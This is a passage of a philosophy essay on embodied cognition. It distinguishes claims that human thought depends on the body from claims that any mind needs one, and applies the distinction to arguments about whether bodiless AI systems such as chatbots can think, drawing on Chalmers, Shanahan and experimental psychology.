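# Embodiment as a Fact about Human Minds and as a Condition on Any Mind

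## What separates a claim about human minds from a claim about any mind?

Embodied cognition is a research programme in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. Its proponents hold that the body, not just the brain, plays a large part in thinking and perceiving. They are reacting against the view, dominant in the study of the mind since the mid-twentieth century, that the brain is a computer and mental processes are its computations. They include psychologists who study how babies learn to reach, linguists who study metaphor, roboticists, and readers of the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. They share no single doctrine, and they do not all mean the same thing by "embodied".

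Writers commonly divide these views into embodied, embedded, extended and enactive cognition, and call the whole family 4E cognition. Embodied cognition, in the narrow sense, is the view that the body outside the brain (its shape, posture and ways of moving) affects how a creature thinks and which concepts it has. Embedded cognition is the view that thinkers reduce their mental work by relying on well-arranged surroundings. For example, children find a quarter of eight more easily by moving pieces of pie than by looking at them. Extended cognition adds that such outside resources can be parts of the thinker's cognitive system. On the enactive view, cognition arises from, or consists in, an organism's active dealings with the world. Some enactivists trace it to the self-maintenance of living things, others to a perceiver's skill in using the ways sensation changes with movement. These are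 roughly the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*. "Embodied" can name either the whole family or one member, an ambiguity that Gallagher acknowledges and accepts in *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition*.

### Shaping thought and making it possible

The literature on embodiment includes both the claim that "the body shapes human thought" and the claim that "embodiment is a necessary condition for cognition", and the two are easy to confuse. The first would be true if, for example, upright posture and grasping hands had influenced human concepts. It would still leave open whether something with no hands, or no body at all, could think in some other way. The second claim rules out thought in anything without a body.

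The stronger sentence appears almost word for word in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, which states that all the different conceptions of embodied cognition "maintain that one necessary condition for cognition is embodiment". Taken literally, this commits the whole field to denying that a bodiless mind is possible. But the sentence reads best as a summary of what researchers assume about the creatures and robots they study, and it is doubtful that anyone meant it to cover every possible mind. According to the same article, the field has no hard and fast tenets on which everybody agrees. The article also defines embodiment as the way an organism's capacities to sense and move let it deal successfully with its environment. That definition covers only organisms, yet one of the article's main illustrations is Herbert, a robot that Rodney Brooks built to wander around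 a laboratory at MIT collecting empty soda cans.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a much looser field. The only tenet everyone shares is that computational cognitive science has underrated the body, and the rest of the discussion falls under three themes. "Conceptualization" is the thesis that the body limits which concepts an organism can acquire, so that organisms with different bodies would understand their surroundings differently. This compares one kind of body with another and does not address thinkers without bodies. "Replacement" is advice to scientists to give up notions such as symbol and inference for others. "Constitution" is the thesis that the body is part of the cognitive system, while a critic would call it only a cause. Whether this has consequences for minds other than ours needs a separate argument. None of the three themes includes the claim that anything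 that thinks must have a body.

The word "all" in the stronger sentence also has a fairly clear counterexample. Gallagher describes a position called weak embodiment, whose most developed version comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Goldman emphasizes representations in the brain whose format derives from the body, such as those that register a limb's position from the inside, and gives the limb itself little role. The philosopher Larry Shapiro has remarked that processes of this kind could just as well occur in a brain in a vat. Goldman adds that the states of such a brain would probably differ in content from those of an ordinary one, since content may depend on what the brain interacts with. The surveys count Goldman as a theorist of embodied cognition, yet on his account the body beyond the skull need not take part in cognition.

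*The Embodied Cognition Research Programme* (Shapiro, 2007), an early summary of the field, is more careful than most. It emphasizes the body's significance "in how and what the organism thinks" but makes no claim about whether thinking is possible without a body.

### Three claims in words and symbols

Some notation makes the issue clearer. Tx means "x thinks", Bx means "x has a body" and Hx means "x is human". ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and □ before a formula means "necessarily".

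The human claim is that human thought depends on the human body. Its scope is this:

∀x((Hx ∧ Tx) → Bx)

Every human who thinks has a body. The unrestricted claim is that any possible thinker must have one:

□∀x(Tx → Bx)

Necessarily, whatever thinks has a body. The H has gone and the box has come in, so the formula covers Martians, angels and machines along with people, and merely possible thinkers along with actual ones. Between these lies the humanlike-mind claim, that a mind like a human's requires a body like a human's. With Mx for "x has a mind like a human's" and B\*x for "x has a body like a human's", it comes out as

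□∀x(Mx → B\*x)

This formula has a box too, but it puts no condition on a mind that is unlike ours.

The formula for the human claim is too easy to satisfy. Every human being has a body, so the formula would be true even if human thought did not depend on the body at all, just as it is true that every human who thinks has a skeleton. Embodied theorists mean that thinking depends on the body, so that changing the body changes the thinking and removing the body ends it. The formula captures the claim's scope but omits this dependence. The omission matters less for the unrestricted claim, because a single possible thinker without a body would refute both the formula and the claim of dependence. However, the unrestricted formula could still be true without the body being what makes thinking possible.

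A claim about any mind implies the same claim about human minds, but no number of facts about humans implies the claim about any mind. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people understand unfamiliar matters by metaphor (an election is a race), that the chain of metaphors must end in some basic concepts, and that these come from moving a human body about. *Up* is basic, for instance, because we stand erect and almost every movement affects or assumes our upright position. Spherical beings, they suggest, would be unable to develop some of our concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes the fair objection that this is speculation, since there are no spherical beings to test. Even if they are right, the spherical beings would still be thinkers with concepts of their own, so the argument supports the claim about humanlike minds but not the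 claim about any mind.

### An old version of the contrast

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers examines what he calls the sense-thought thesis, that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. The thesis goes back to Aristotle, who wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, and to Aquinas, who wrote that nothing is in the intellect that was not previously in the senses. Chalmers separates a human version, which applies only to humans, from what he calls an unrestricted version, which applies to all possible thinkers. He observes that philosophers and psychologists have given most of their attention to the human version.

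Chalmers notes that Aristotle and Aquinas accept the thesis for humans but reject it for thinkers in general, because they hold that angels and God can think without any capacity to sense. He suggests that this gives the rejection of the unrestricted thesis some initial historical support. That support is probably slight for readers who do not believe in angels, but the two positions are logically consistent. Aristotle and Aquinas thought as hard as anyone about how human thought depends on the senses, and they saw no inconsistency in denying that dependence for other thinkers.

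Sensing is different from having a body. Chalmers brings the two closer by counting the bodily senses, such as the sense of where one's limbs are, and he says his arguments would work equally well if the thesis were about sensorimotor capacities. But a living body with no working senses is still alive, so someone who thinks life is what matters could give up the sense-thought thesis and keep the unrestricted claim about bodies.

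### What kind of "must"

The box in the formulas can stand for any of several kinds of necessity. Philosophers explain these using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A necessary truth holds in all of the worlds included, and the kinds differ in which worlds are included. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) has examples of each.

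Nothing can travel faster than light, because the laws of nature rule it out. This is lawful necessity. If there could be a universe with other laws, things might go faster there. A more familiar example, from PhilPapers' *nomological necessity*, is that increased heat at constant volume means higher pressure.

Gold's having atomic number 79 is a metaphysical necessity, meaning that it is true in every possible world, including any with different laws of nature. A yellow metal with a different atomic number would not be gold, however closely it resembled gold. It took chemistry to discover gold's atomic number, so a metaphysical necessity need not be evident to someone who knows only what the word "gold" means.

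No bachelor is married. This is conceptual necessity, and here the meaning of the word is enough. No survey of bachelors could add anything.

On the usual view, whatever is metaphysically necessary is also necessary under the laws of nature, but not the reverse. A minority of philosophers, the necessitarians, think those laws hold in every possible world, so for them the two kinds of necessity are nearly the same.

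The claim that any mind must have a body means something different depending on the kind of necessity involved. If the necessity is conceptual, "a thinker without a body" is a contradiction, like "a married bachelor". This is hard to believe, because people have argued for centuries about what angels think without any sign that they misunderstood the word "think", although the contradiction could be hidden. If the necessity is metaphysical, having a body is part of what thinking is, as having a particular atomic number is part of what gold is, and we might have to discover this. If the necessity is lawful, no bodiless thinker exists in any universe with our physics, though one might exist in a universe with different physics. Lawful necessity would be enough to rule out building a bodiless thinker, so an argument that such thinkers exist in some remote possible world gives an engineer little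 hope.

Ordinary speech also has a weaker "cannot". One cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. People use this weaker sense in some claims about bodies and minds, which are then easily mistaken for stronger claims. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human with no working senses from birth, including bodily senses, would never come to think, "at least given standard biology and today's medical technology". He allows that future technology might enable some thought in such a person. In that case, even the human sense-thought thesis would be strictly false, though a version covering only humans who have actually lived could still be true.

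### Some thinking or all thinking

Claims that thinking involves the body differ in whether they cover only humans or any thinker. They also differ in how much thinking they cover. A claim might apply only to some thoughts, such as the thought of a kick, or to all of them, including the thought that one plus one is two. People often confuse these two distinctions, but they are independent, so there are four possible positions.

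| | Some thinking involves the body | All thinking involves the body |
|---|---|---|
| **Human thinkers** | People draw on sensory or motor capacities when they think of *red* or *kick*, but perhaps not when they think of *two*. | Every human concept, including *two* and *justice*, has a sensory or bodily basis. |
| **Any possible thinker** | Nothing could fully grasp *walking* without a body, but something without a body might do arithmetic. | Nothing could think at all without a body, not even that one plus one is two. |

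A view about human minds does not settle what is true of every mind, as the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's position shows. Barsalou is a leading defender of the view that human concepts, including abstract ones, reuse the brain's sensory and motor systems. On this view, thinking of a lake reactivates some of the processes involved in seeing, hearing and swimming in lakes. The opposing view is that concepts are amodal, connected with what they stand for as arbitrarily as the word "lake" is. Chalmers, citing a 2016 article, notes that Barsalou nonetheless allows that AI systems might have amodal concepts. All human thinking may therefore have a sensory basis while some other thinker's does not. Barsalou (2026), in *Grounded Cognition*, opens by saying that cognition emerges as processes like memory and language interact with the senses, the body and the environment. He does not restrict "cognition"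 to humans there, but one cannot infer from this alone that he means every possible mind.

Chalmers, by contrast, finds it plausible that some human concepts have a sensory component, and arguable that no thinker could fully possess the concept of walking without perceiving a body and its actions. That condition would apply to any possible thinker, but it concerns thinking about walking, and he sees no reason to extend it to arithmetic.

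The claim in the lower left cell, "any thinker needs a body for some of its thinking", is ambiguous. It can mean that certain thoughts require a body in whoever has them, which is Chalmers's view about walking. This leaves open the possibility of a bodiless thinker that never has those thoughts. It can also mean that every thinker must have some thoughts that require a body, which makes a bodiless thinker impossible. Somebody might say, for example, that adding two and two does not itself involve the body, but that nobody could do sums without also having some grasp of things seen and handled. This second reading would be enough for □∀x(Tx → Bx), even if much thinking did not involve the body. It would need a separate argument, though, because the fact that some thoughts are bodily does not show that every thinker must have such thoughts.

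The words "weak" and "strong" are also used in two different senses. For Chalmers, the strong embodied mind thesis is that bodily processes partly constitute all thinking, and the weak thesis is that they partly constitute some of it. Gallagher, following Adrian Alsmith and Frederique de Vignemont, calls an account strong if it gives an important explanatory role to the body outside the nervous system, and weak if it gives that role to representations of the body in the brain. A theorist's view could be strong in either sense and weak in the other, so a claim to have evidence against "strong embodied cognition" is ambiguous until the sense is specified.

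### What needs the body, which body, and when

Gallagher opens his survey with challenge questions, adapted from Goldman and de Vignemont, for anyone who proposes an embodied theory. The first two are which notion of embodiment the theorist means, and which parts of cognition are supposed to be embodied and how fully. Anyone who claims that minds need bodies has to answer these questions before the claim can be tested.

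Thought, perception, consciousness and intelligence are different things, and an argument that one of them requires a body may not carry over to the others. Chalmers uses "thinking" for acts such as judging and wondering and for states such as believing and desiring, with judging as the central case. A proof that perceiving requires a moving body would not show that a being that perceives nothing needs a body to judge that there are infinitely many primes. (Chalmers calls a being that thinks but has never been able to sense or form images a "pure thinker"; whether one is possible is a further question.) Intelligence, if it means only success at tasks, might be present without consciousness. An author who moves from "mind" to "perception" to "understanding" during an argument has probably changed the claim.

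How much the unrestricted claim excludes also depends heavily on what counts as a body. Definitions range from any physical thing that affects its surroundings and is affected by them, to a machine with sensors and motors, to a machine shaped roughly like an animal, to a living organism that maintains itself. If only living things have bodies, the claim excludes every robot so far built. If a camera and a pair of wheels are enough, the robot Herbert has a body. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, complains that nobody seems able to define embodiment in a way that excludes trivial cases, such as merely being situated in a complex environment.

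Chalmers meets the same difficulty with sensing. He finds three strands in the notion: input from the outside world, a rich sort of experience, and a picture-like or analogue form of representation. Requiring all three would make the thesis he is attacking very demanding and therefore easy to refute, so he stipulates that any one of them is enough. This gives him the weakest version of the sense-thought thesis, and the fairest to argue against. A defender of the claim that minds need bodies can likewise adopt a generous definition of "body", but the claim then excludes very little.

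The remaining variable is time. A thinker might need a body now, or might need only to have had one. Chalmers's official thesis looks to the past: necessarily, if something thinks at a time t, it was able to sense at t or at some earlier time. With Txt for "x thinks at t", Sxt for "x is able to sense at t" and ∃ for "there is", this becomes

□∀x∀t(Txt → ∃t′(t′ ≤ t ∧ Sxt′))

A present-directed version would be □∀x∀t(Txt → Sxt). The past-directed thesis allows that a person could lose every sense and still think thoughts that rest on earlier experience. The present-directed version rules this out unless one relaxes it, as Chalmers thinks an Aristotelian would, to also count imagery that remains after the senses are lost.

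A case of the kind that the philosopher Peter Unger devised in 1966 shows the difference between the past-directed and present-directed theses. A thinker has lost all capacity to sense, and an exact duplicate comes into existence in that condition, with no past. The past-directed thesis implies that the duplicate cannot think, although nothing inside it differs from the original. Some who believe that thought needs sensory grounding accept this result. Chalmers suggests that those who cannot accept it would do better with the present-directed version.

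Much of the evidence for embodiment concerns past-directed dependence. The psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith followed four babies from the age of three weeks to one year as they learned to reach for toys, two of whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes in full. Gabriel flapped his arms so wildly that he had to learn to damp them, while Hannah, a quiet baby, had to find enough force to lift her arm at all. Each found a solution that fitted his or her own body, and Thelen argued that children learn their first categories through such efforts. Embodied theorists conclude from this that thought and language would not occur without earlier bodily action. That may be true of babies, but the observations do not show whether an adult who has acquired these abilities still needs a body to exercise them, or whether something that was never a baby could acquire similar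 abilities in another way.

### A body and a physical realisation

One quick argument would make the question go away: a computer program runs on a server, and a server is a physical object, so every program has a body.

The premises are true, but they establish only that the program is physically realised, meaning that some physical system carries it out. Every theorist of the mind who is not a dualist already thinks the same of human thought, including the computational tradition that the 4E authors oppose, which has always held that thinking goes on in a physical brain. If physical realisation were enough for having a body, a brain in a vat would be fully embodied and the 4E authors would have no disagreement with that tradition. The unrestricted claim would then mean only that thinkers must be physical, which would rule out angels but not servers.

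4E authors usually use "body" to mean something beyond the organ that does the computing. They mean limbs, posture, and sense organs whose input changes as the creature moves. The robot Herbert, though simple, has a body in this sense. As it rolls forward, its sensors receive new input, which determines where it rolls next. If it had different wheels or its sensors were elsewhere, it would move around the laboratory differently. By contrast, one can usually move a program to a server of a different make and get the same results, provided the new machine runs the same code. The shape and weight of the rack don't affect what the program does. The server has the role for the program that the brain has in the traditional picture of human beings, but nothing has the role of the limbs.

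The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Some 4E theorists describe the relation between an agent and its environment as coupling. In the technical sense that Gallagher quotes, two things are coupled when the equation that describes the behaviour of one contains a term for the behaviour of the other. A program that controls the heating of its building fits this definition, because the room temperature affects how the program's state changes and the program's state affects how the temperature changes. If any sort of coupling were enough for having a body, many programs would have one. So would the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning weights close the valve that supplies the steam driving them, yet few people believe that the governor has the kind of body on which thought is supposed to depend. Most 4E theorists want something richer, though they disagree about what.

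A disembodied system is therefore a physical system that lacks a body in whichever of these richer senses an argument uses. The same machine can be embodied in one argument and disembodied in another. Herbert, a robot that collects soda cans, has a body by the standard of a sensorimotor theory, but not by the standard of a theory on which only living things have bodies.

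## Why does a claim about human minds not rule out a disembodied artificial mind?

People who doubt that a chatbot has a mind often give its lack of a body as the reason. Their argument usually has one premise and a conclusion:

> This system has no body.
>
> So this system has no mind.

A system's lack of a body does not by itself show that it has no mind, any more than its lack of kidneys would. The argument needs another premise connecting minds with bodies, which people tend to leave out because it seems too obvious to mention. The human claim, the humanlike-mind claim and the unrestricted claim are all candidates, but the conclusion follows only if the premise is the unrestricted claim that any mind requires a body.

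### Filling the gap

Let *a* be the system and ¬ mean "not". If we equate having a mind with thinking, the premise is ¬Ba and the conclusion is ¬Ta.

Suppose the missing premise is the unrestricted claim that whatever thinks must have a body, □∀x(Tx → Bx). Then if the system thinks, it has a body (Ta → Ba). It has no body, so it does not think. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises.

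If the premise is instead the human claim, ∀x((Hx ∧ Tx) → Bx), applying it to the system gives (Ha ∧ Ta) → Ba. Since the system has no body, it is not a human thinker, but we already knew it was not human. This leaves open whether it thinks. The argument is invalid because both premises would be true and the conclusion false in a world where all human thought depends on the human body but the system thinks without a body. More evidence about people would not help, because the argument fails even if the human claim is true.

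The humanlike-mind claim, □∀x(Mx → B\*x), implies that a system with no body has no mind like a human's, because it has no body like a human's. This would be true whether the system had no mind at all or a mind of another kind. An octopus also lacks a body like a human's, but few people infer that it has no mind.

Chalmers sets out an argument of the same form about the senses. It holds that genuine thought requires sensory capacities and that language models lack them, so language models lack genuine thought. He focuses on the claim that any thinker must be able to sense, partly because a claim limited to humans would not apply to AI systems. He rejects this claim, and notes that one could also dispute whether language models lack senses, since they receive text as input.

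One can also deny that AI systems lack bodies. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the moral standing of AI, says that consciousness of any kind "does not exist apart from embodiment". But the paper counts interfaces, servers, training data and energy grids as the bodies of AI systems, so its claim gives no reason to deny that they are conscious.

The argument is valid only if "body" means the same thing in both premises. The meaning changes if each premise seems obvious for a different reason: a thinker needs a body because it has to exist somewhere, and a chatbot has no body because it has no limbs. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) gives a definition that would avoid this mistake. Shanahan calls chatbots disembodied, although they run on physical computers, because they do not interact in continuous time with a lasting, spatially extended world through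 a body located in one part of it. Text-only chatbots clearly have no body in this sense. But then the claim that any mind needs a body means that nothing could think without that sort of interaction, which is not obvious.

Shanahan does not make that claim. He concludes that these systems lack the foundations of mind "as it arises in biology", then asks what conception of consciousness might suit something so unlike an animal. He takes seriously the argument against calling them conscious, which is that people learned to use the word among other embodied people, but he doesn't consider it decisive.

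### How strong the "must" has to be

A claim about embodiment must cover machines, not only humans, to rule out disembodied artificial minds. It does not have to be the strongest such claim, which holds in every possible world.

To rule out a disembodied artificial mind, it is enough to show that the laws of nature require minds to have bodies, because any machine that engineers build will obey those laws. Similarly, a patent examiner can reject a perpetual-motion machine because it conflicts with thermodynamics, without showing that energy is conserved in every possible world.

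Chalmers argues that a being could in principle think without ever having been able to sense. If he is right, a lack of senses does not by itself entail a lack of thought. A law of nature might still connect the two, but anyone who relies on such a law would have to identify it.

Strictly, the argument is valid even without the box. If ∀x(Tx → Bx) is true, it is true of everything that ever exists, including machines that nobody has built yet. But to know that it is true of them, we would need a reason that applies to machines nobody has examined, such as a law of nature.

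A claim about human minds can be a law of nature and still apply only to human minds. It may well be a law that a human brain with no bodily input from the start never comes to think. But that would be a law about human brains, and it would not apply to computers, just as the boiling point of water does not apply to mercury.

To show that every mind needs a body, one would have to find out what the body contributes to thought and then show that nothing else could contribute it. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that something else could. They define intelligence as having motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causality and the ability to learn from experience. They argue that prediction needs only patterns in data, while the other three need grounding, which is a consistent connection between symbols and things outside them.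 Learning about causes, they add, also needs interaction, so that the agent can find out what its actions change. In their view, a digital environment could supply both grounding and interaction.

The main example is a language-model agent on the internet that has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell code fixes, compare the returns from different kinds of work and put more effort into whatever pays best. A human helper transfers money and gets past websites' bot checks, but contributes no ideas. A defender of embodiment could object that the agent is borrowing the helper's body. That seems fair for some of the helper's tasks, but it is hard to see how transferring money would give the agent its understanding of which work pays.

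Ma and Narayanan's argument depends largely on how they define intelligence. They treat consciousness and emotion as features of human intelligence but not as requirements for intelligence in general, and they acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. So even if their argument succeeds, someone could still hold that it is a law of nature that consciousness requires a body.

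### No feasible route

A more modest opponent might accept that the laws of nature permit minds without bodies but still hold that there is no feasible way to create one. Perhaps only a body in the physical world can practically provide experience varied and consistent enough for a mind to develop. Ma and Narayanan consider the objection that digital environments carry too little information to stand in for reality. They call this a practical constraint, not a theoretical one, but concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment because a consistent simulated environment is so complex to create. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating such models as people, reports a similar distinction between whether cognition can be described in computational terms and whether scaling up machine learning can feasibly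 recreate open-ended human cognition.

A feasibility claim would exclude bodiless minds in practice but not in principle. If it is not feasible to build a bodiless mind today, then no bodiless machine now running has a mind, since anything engineers have built was feasible to build. But what is feasible can change, as it did with going to the Moon, which was not feasible in 1900 but was still possible in principle.

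The claim also has to account for a mind that develops in a body and later runs without one. Engineers might train a program in a robot, let it learn by interacting with its surroundings, and then copy it to a server with no robot attached. If the copy could still think, it would be a thinker without a body, even if no such thinker could have developed without one. Ma and Narayanan's concession that embodied systems will probably come first is compatible with this possibility.

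### Every mind so far

The claim that every mind we know of has had a body is weaker than any of these. It is true, but it only summarizes the cases people have examined, and a new machine is not among them.

We often generalise from examined cases to unexamined ones, and usually we are right to. If a biologist discovers a new species of monkey, we can be confident that its thinking, like that of other monkeys, goes on in an animal with a body. Generalising to machines is riskier because, as Shanahan points out, we share with the bee, the octopus and the cat a common biological heritage as well as embodiment. Every mind we have examined has belonged to an animal with a body, but that animal was also made of living cells and descended from other animals. The evidence therefore supports "every mind must have ancestors" just as well as "every mind must have a body".

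To separate these features, we would have to find out whether anything without a body thinks. Until recently there were no plausible candidates, and the ones we have now are the systems in dispute. Anyone who counts chatbots as further examples of bodiless things without minds, because they have no bodies, is assuming the conclusion.

Ma and Narayanan also reject the inference that, because all existing intelligent agents are embodied organisms, any intelligent agent must be one. They suggest that survival is just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and that a digital agent with a hard enough goal in a rich enough environment could be intelligent too. This is speculation, but it is a rival explanation of why the minds we know belong to organisms, and the fact that they all do doesn't rule it out.

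### What the human claim is worth as evidence

The claim that human thought depends on the body can support the claim that any mind must depend on a body without entailing it. If any mind must depend on a body, then human minds must. So if we learn that human thought does depend on the body, we should become more confident in the general claim. How much more depends on how likely the finding would have been if the general claim were false.

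Here is an example with invented numbers. Let U be the unrestricted claim, understood as a claim of dependence, and let D be the proposition that human thought depends on the human body. P(U) is the probability of U, and P(D | ¬U) is the probability of D if U is false. U implies D, so P(D | U) = 1, and Bayes' theorem gives

P(U | D) = P(U) / [P(U) + P(D | ¬U) × P(¬U)]

Suppose we start with P(U) = 0.2. If D had a probability of 0.8 even without U, learning D raises the probability of U to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.24. If D had a probability of only 0.4 without U, learning D raises it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.38.

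The case for a figure like 0.8 comes from evolution. Human brains evolved inside bodies, and much of what they do is run those bodies. Because the body was always there, there was no selection pressure for thought that could work without it. We should therefore expect human thought to depend on the body whether or not every possible mind needs one. This fits Chalmers's remark that even strong evidence that human concepts have a sensory basis would do little to rule out nonhuman systems whose concepts have none.

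To justify 0.4, we would need some reason to find the dependence surprising. Suppose that reasoning looked like a general-purpose process, and that humans' other complex abilities usually survived the loss of whatever the body had once contributed to them. Then, unless every mind needed a body, we might expect at least some human thought to have become independent of the body too. If all of it turned out to depend on the body, that would need explaining, and the unrestricted claim would explain it.

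The figure also depends on what D is. Almost everyone expects some human thinking to involve the body, so finding that it does can hardly change anyone's mind about U. With a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.8, that finding raises the probability of U only from 0.2 to about 0.21. The finding that all human thinking depends on the body, including arithmetic, would be much stronger evidence but much harder to establish.

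Any doubt about D lowers the probability of U further, because U cannot be true if D is false. Someone who is 90% confident in D should multiply the figures above by 0.9, which gives about 0.21 and 0.35. Evidence about human beings can therefore lower the probability of U more than it can raise it.

Even 0.38 is far below the confidence with which people say that a chatbot has no mind because it has no body. Someone who accepts that figure and is certain that the chatbot has no body should put the probability that it has no mind at 0.38 or higher. Any confidence above 0.38 would have to come from other reasons, such as how the system works.

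### The premise in published arguments

*Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a review of neuroscience and AI, observes that human intelligence develops through sensory and physical interaction, while language models learn only from text, and concludes that the models' understanding is "detached and abstract". The facts about humans show only that the models learned in a different way. To conclude that their understanding is worse, one must add the missing premise that a better kind is available only through sensing and acting. Even with that premise, the argument would still allow that the models have some understanding.

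Other authors draw a narrower conclusion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues from the bodily and social development of human cognition that these systems are not capable of a "human-form of reasoning", but allows that some AI systems may have a form of understanding. This argument requires only that a humanlike mind needs a body. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) likewise denies that current models have humanlike, experiential understanding, partly because they lack a body, but calls it a mistake to treat that lack as proof that a model has no access to meaning.

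Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) offer a fuller argument of this kind in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*. They distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, which is the continuous monitoring and regulation of one's own states, such as hunger and temperature. They argue that signals from these internal states contribute to emotion, memory and empathy in humans. Language models that also process images have nothing equivalent, and the researchers argue that these models need it to achieve "human-level generalization" and behave well towards people.

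Their premise is close to the humanlike-mind claim, although their question whether a system without a body can "truly comprehend the world" sounds like the start of an argument for the unrestricted claim. They use human performance as the standard, and USC Chan, the University of Southern California division where some of the authors work, presents Kadambi's view as being about what AI needs to better reflect human intelligence. The premise may be even weaker than the humanlike-mind claim, because they propose variables inside the model for things like energy and thermal stress rather than a humanlike body. According to UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, a press release about the group's later paper in *Neuron*, such variables need not replicate human biology and could track uncertainty or processing load. A program on a server could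 have all of these variables.

One of the illustrations also fits poorly with the argument. Several models failed to recognise a human figure in a pattern of dots placed at its joints. The press release attributes people's success to a lifetime of bodily experience, but it also mentions that newborns can do it. Newborns have had very little bodily experience, so the human ability may come more from evolution than from having lived in a body.

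*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) makes the most ambitious of these arguments. Bakshi argues that general intelligence is subject to 23 constraints, including causal reasoning, cultural transmission and embodiment, and that progress on one does not bring progress on the others. His argument therefore doesn't rest on the lack of a body alone. If he is right, no single advance in design, and no amount of scaling alone, will produce artificial general intelligence. He says explicitly that he is not arguing that such intelligence is impossible.

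Human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study, so Bakshi works, as he puts it, from a sample of one. To avoid mistaking human peculiarities for requirements, he keeps a constraint only if any general intelligence would have to satisfy it. General intelligence here means the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information. A property counts as necessary if a system without it would fall short in some substantial class of domains.

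Embodiment is on the list, so he needs a premise about all general intelligence, but most of his evidence concerns humans. He cites Lakoff and Johnson on the bodily origins of concepts, and the neurologist Antonio Damasio on patients who, having lost access to certain bodily signals, reason well but decide badly. He adds that the law of assault and trespass presupposes people with bodies, and that scarcity of food shaped human attention and memory. He leaves open whether an AI system that never faced such scarcity lacks something general intelligence requires or is "merely a different kind of intelligence".

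He does not think this evidence supports the strong claim that nothing without a body could have general intelligence. He defends a moderate position instead, that embodied grounding provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. He also admits that he has defended the necessity of embodiment less strongly than that of causal reasoning or symbol grounding. This assessment is fair, but if the evidence does not show that every general intelligence needs a body, embodiment has not clearly passed his own test for inclusion on the list. He nevertheless concludes that the path to artificial general intelligence, if there is one, runs through embodiment.

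The moderate position also allows a bodiless machine to have those structures. It rules out getting them from language alone, but there are options besides language and a body. Bakshi himself says that embodiment is neither sufficient nor necessary for symbol grounding, since devices that convert physical properties into signals could ground a system without biological embodiment. Even the strong claim would concern only general intelligence, the ability to acquire competence in any domain given enough time and information. A dog lacks that ability but presumably has a mind.

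## What can experiments on human beings show about minds in general?

Experiments on people can refute a claim about every possible mind, but they cannot prove one. For example, a single person who thinks without hands refutes the claim that nothing can think without hands. Finding many thinkers with hands would not prove the claim, and neither would finding that people think less well after losing their hands.

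People with unusual bodies are especially informative about whether a mental ability requires a bodily feature, as long as they lack that feature and still have the ability. Someone who lost both hands at forty refutes the claim that thinking requires hands, but not the claim that it requires having had them. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (2021), a review of such experiments, gives the usual reasoning that if some bodily experience is crucial for a task, people who never had it should do measurably worse. If they do as well as everyone else, the experience is not necessary for that task, though it might still be necessary for another.

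Psychologists usually want to know how people ordinarily think, and an exception is weaker evidence about that than about what every mind must have. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020) describes people born with paralysed faces, some of whom recognise other people's expressions efficiently although they cannot copy them. The paper calls this an existence proof, but adds that people with mobile faces may still rely on covert copying, because the paralysed participants may have developed unusually efficient vision to compensate. That possibility makes it harder to draw conclusions about ordinary people, but it doesn't affect the case against a claim that every mind must have some feature, because a mind that compensates for lacking the feature still lacks it.

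### Eye movements and sentences about pens

In *Deictic Codes for the Embodiment of Cognition* (1997), Dana Ballard, Mary Hayhoe and colleagues described an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. The participants used a mouse to move blocks from a supply to a work area while a device tracked their eyes. They could easily have remembered a block's colour and position from one look, but they usually looked at the pattern, picked up a block, looked at the pattern again and put the block down. The researchers proposed that people got the colour from the first look and the position from the second, fetching each when they needed it so that they kept hardly anything in working memory.

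When the experimenters put the pattern farther away, so that each look took more effort, people looked less often and remembered more. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people rely partly on eye movements to copy the pattern, but can rely more on memory instead. Clark (2008), in *Pressing the Flesh*, counts Ballard's work among the projects of the embodied approach. The work fits well with the view he calls extended functionalism, on which the body is a means of assembling a larger system that does the thinking.

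The action-sentence compatibility effect seemed to show that the body plays a part in understanding language. In 2002 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked 35 people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People answered faster when the movement matched the sentence, for example when they moved towards themselves after "Art handed you the pen". The effect was 155 milliseconds, against an average response time of about 1.8 seconds. Researchers usually interpreted this to mean that understanding the sentence involves internally rehearsing the action, which then helps or hinders the real movement.

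Other laboratories reported similar effects, but one researcher later published nine experiments, eight of which failed to produce it. For *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) registered their method and analysis in advance, then ran one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. Glenberg was one of the researchers. Participants held down a key while they listened to a sentence. If it made sense, they released the key and pressed another one, nearer or farther away depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The analysis covered 1,278 people.

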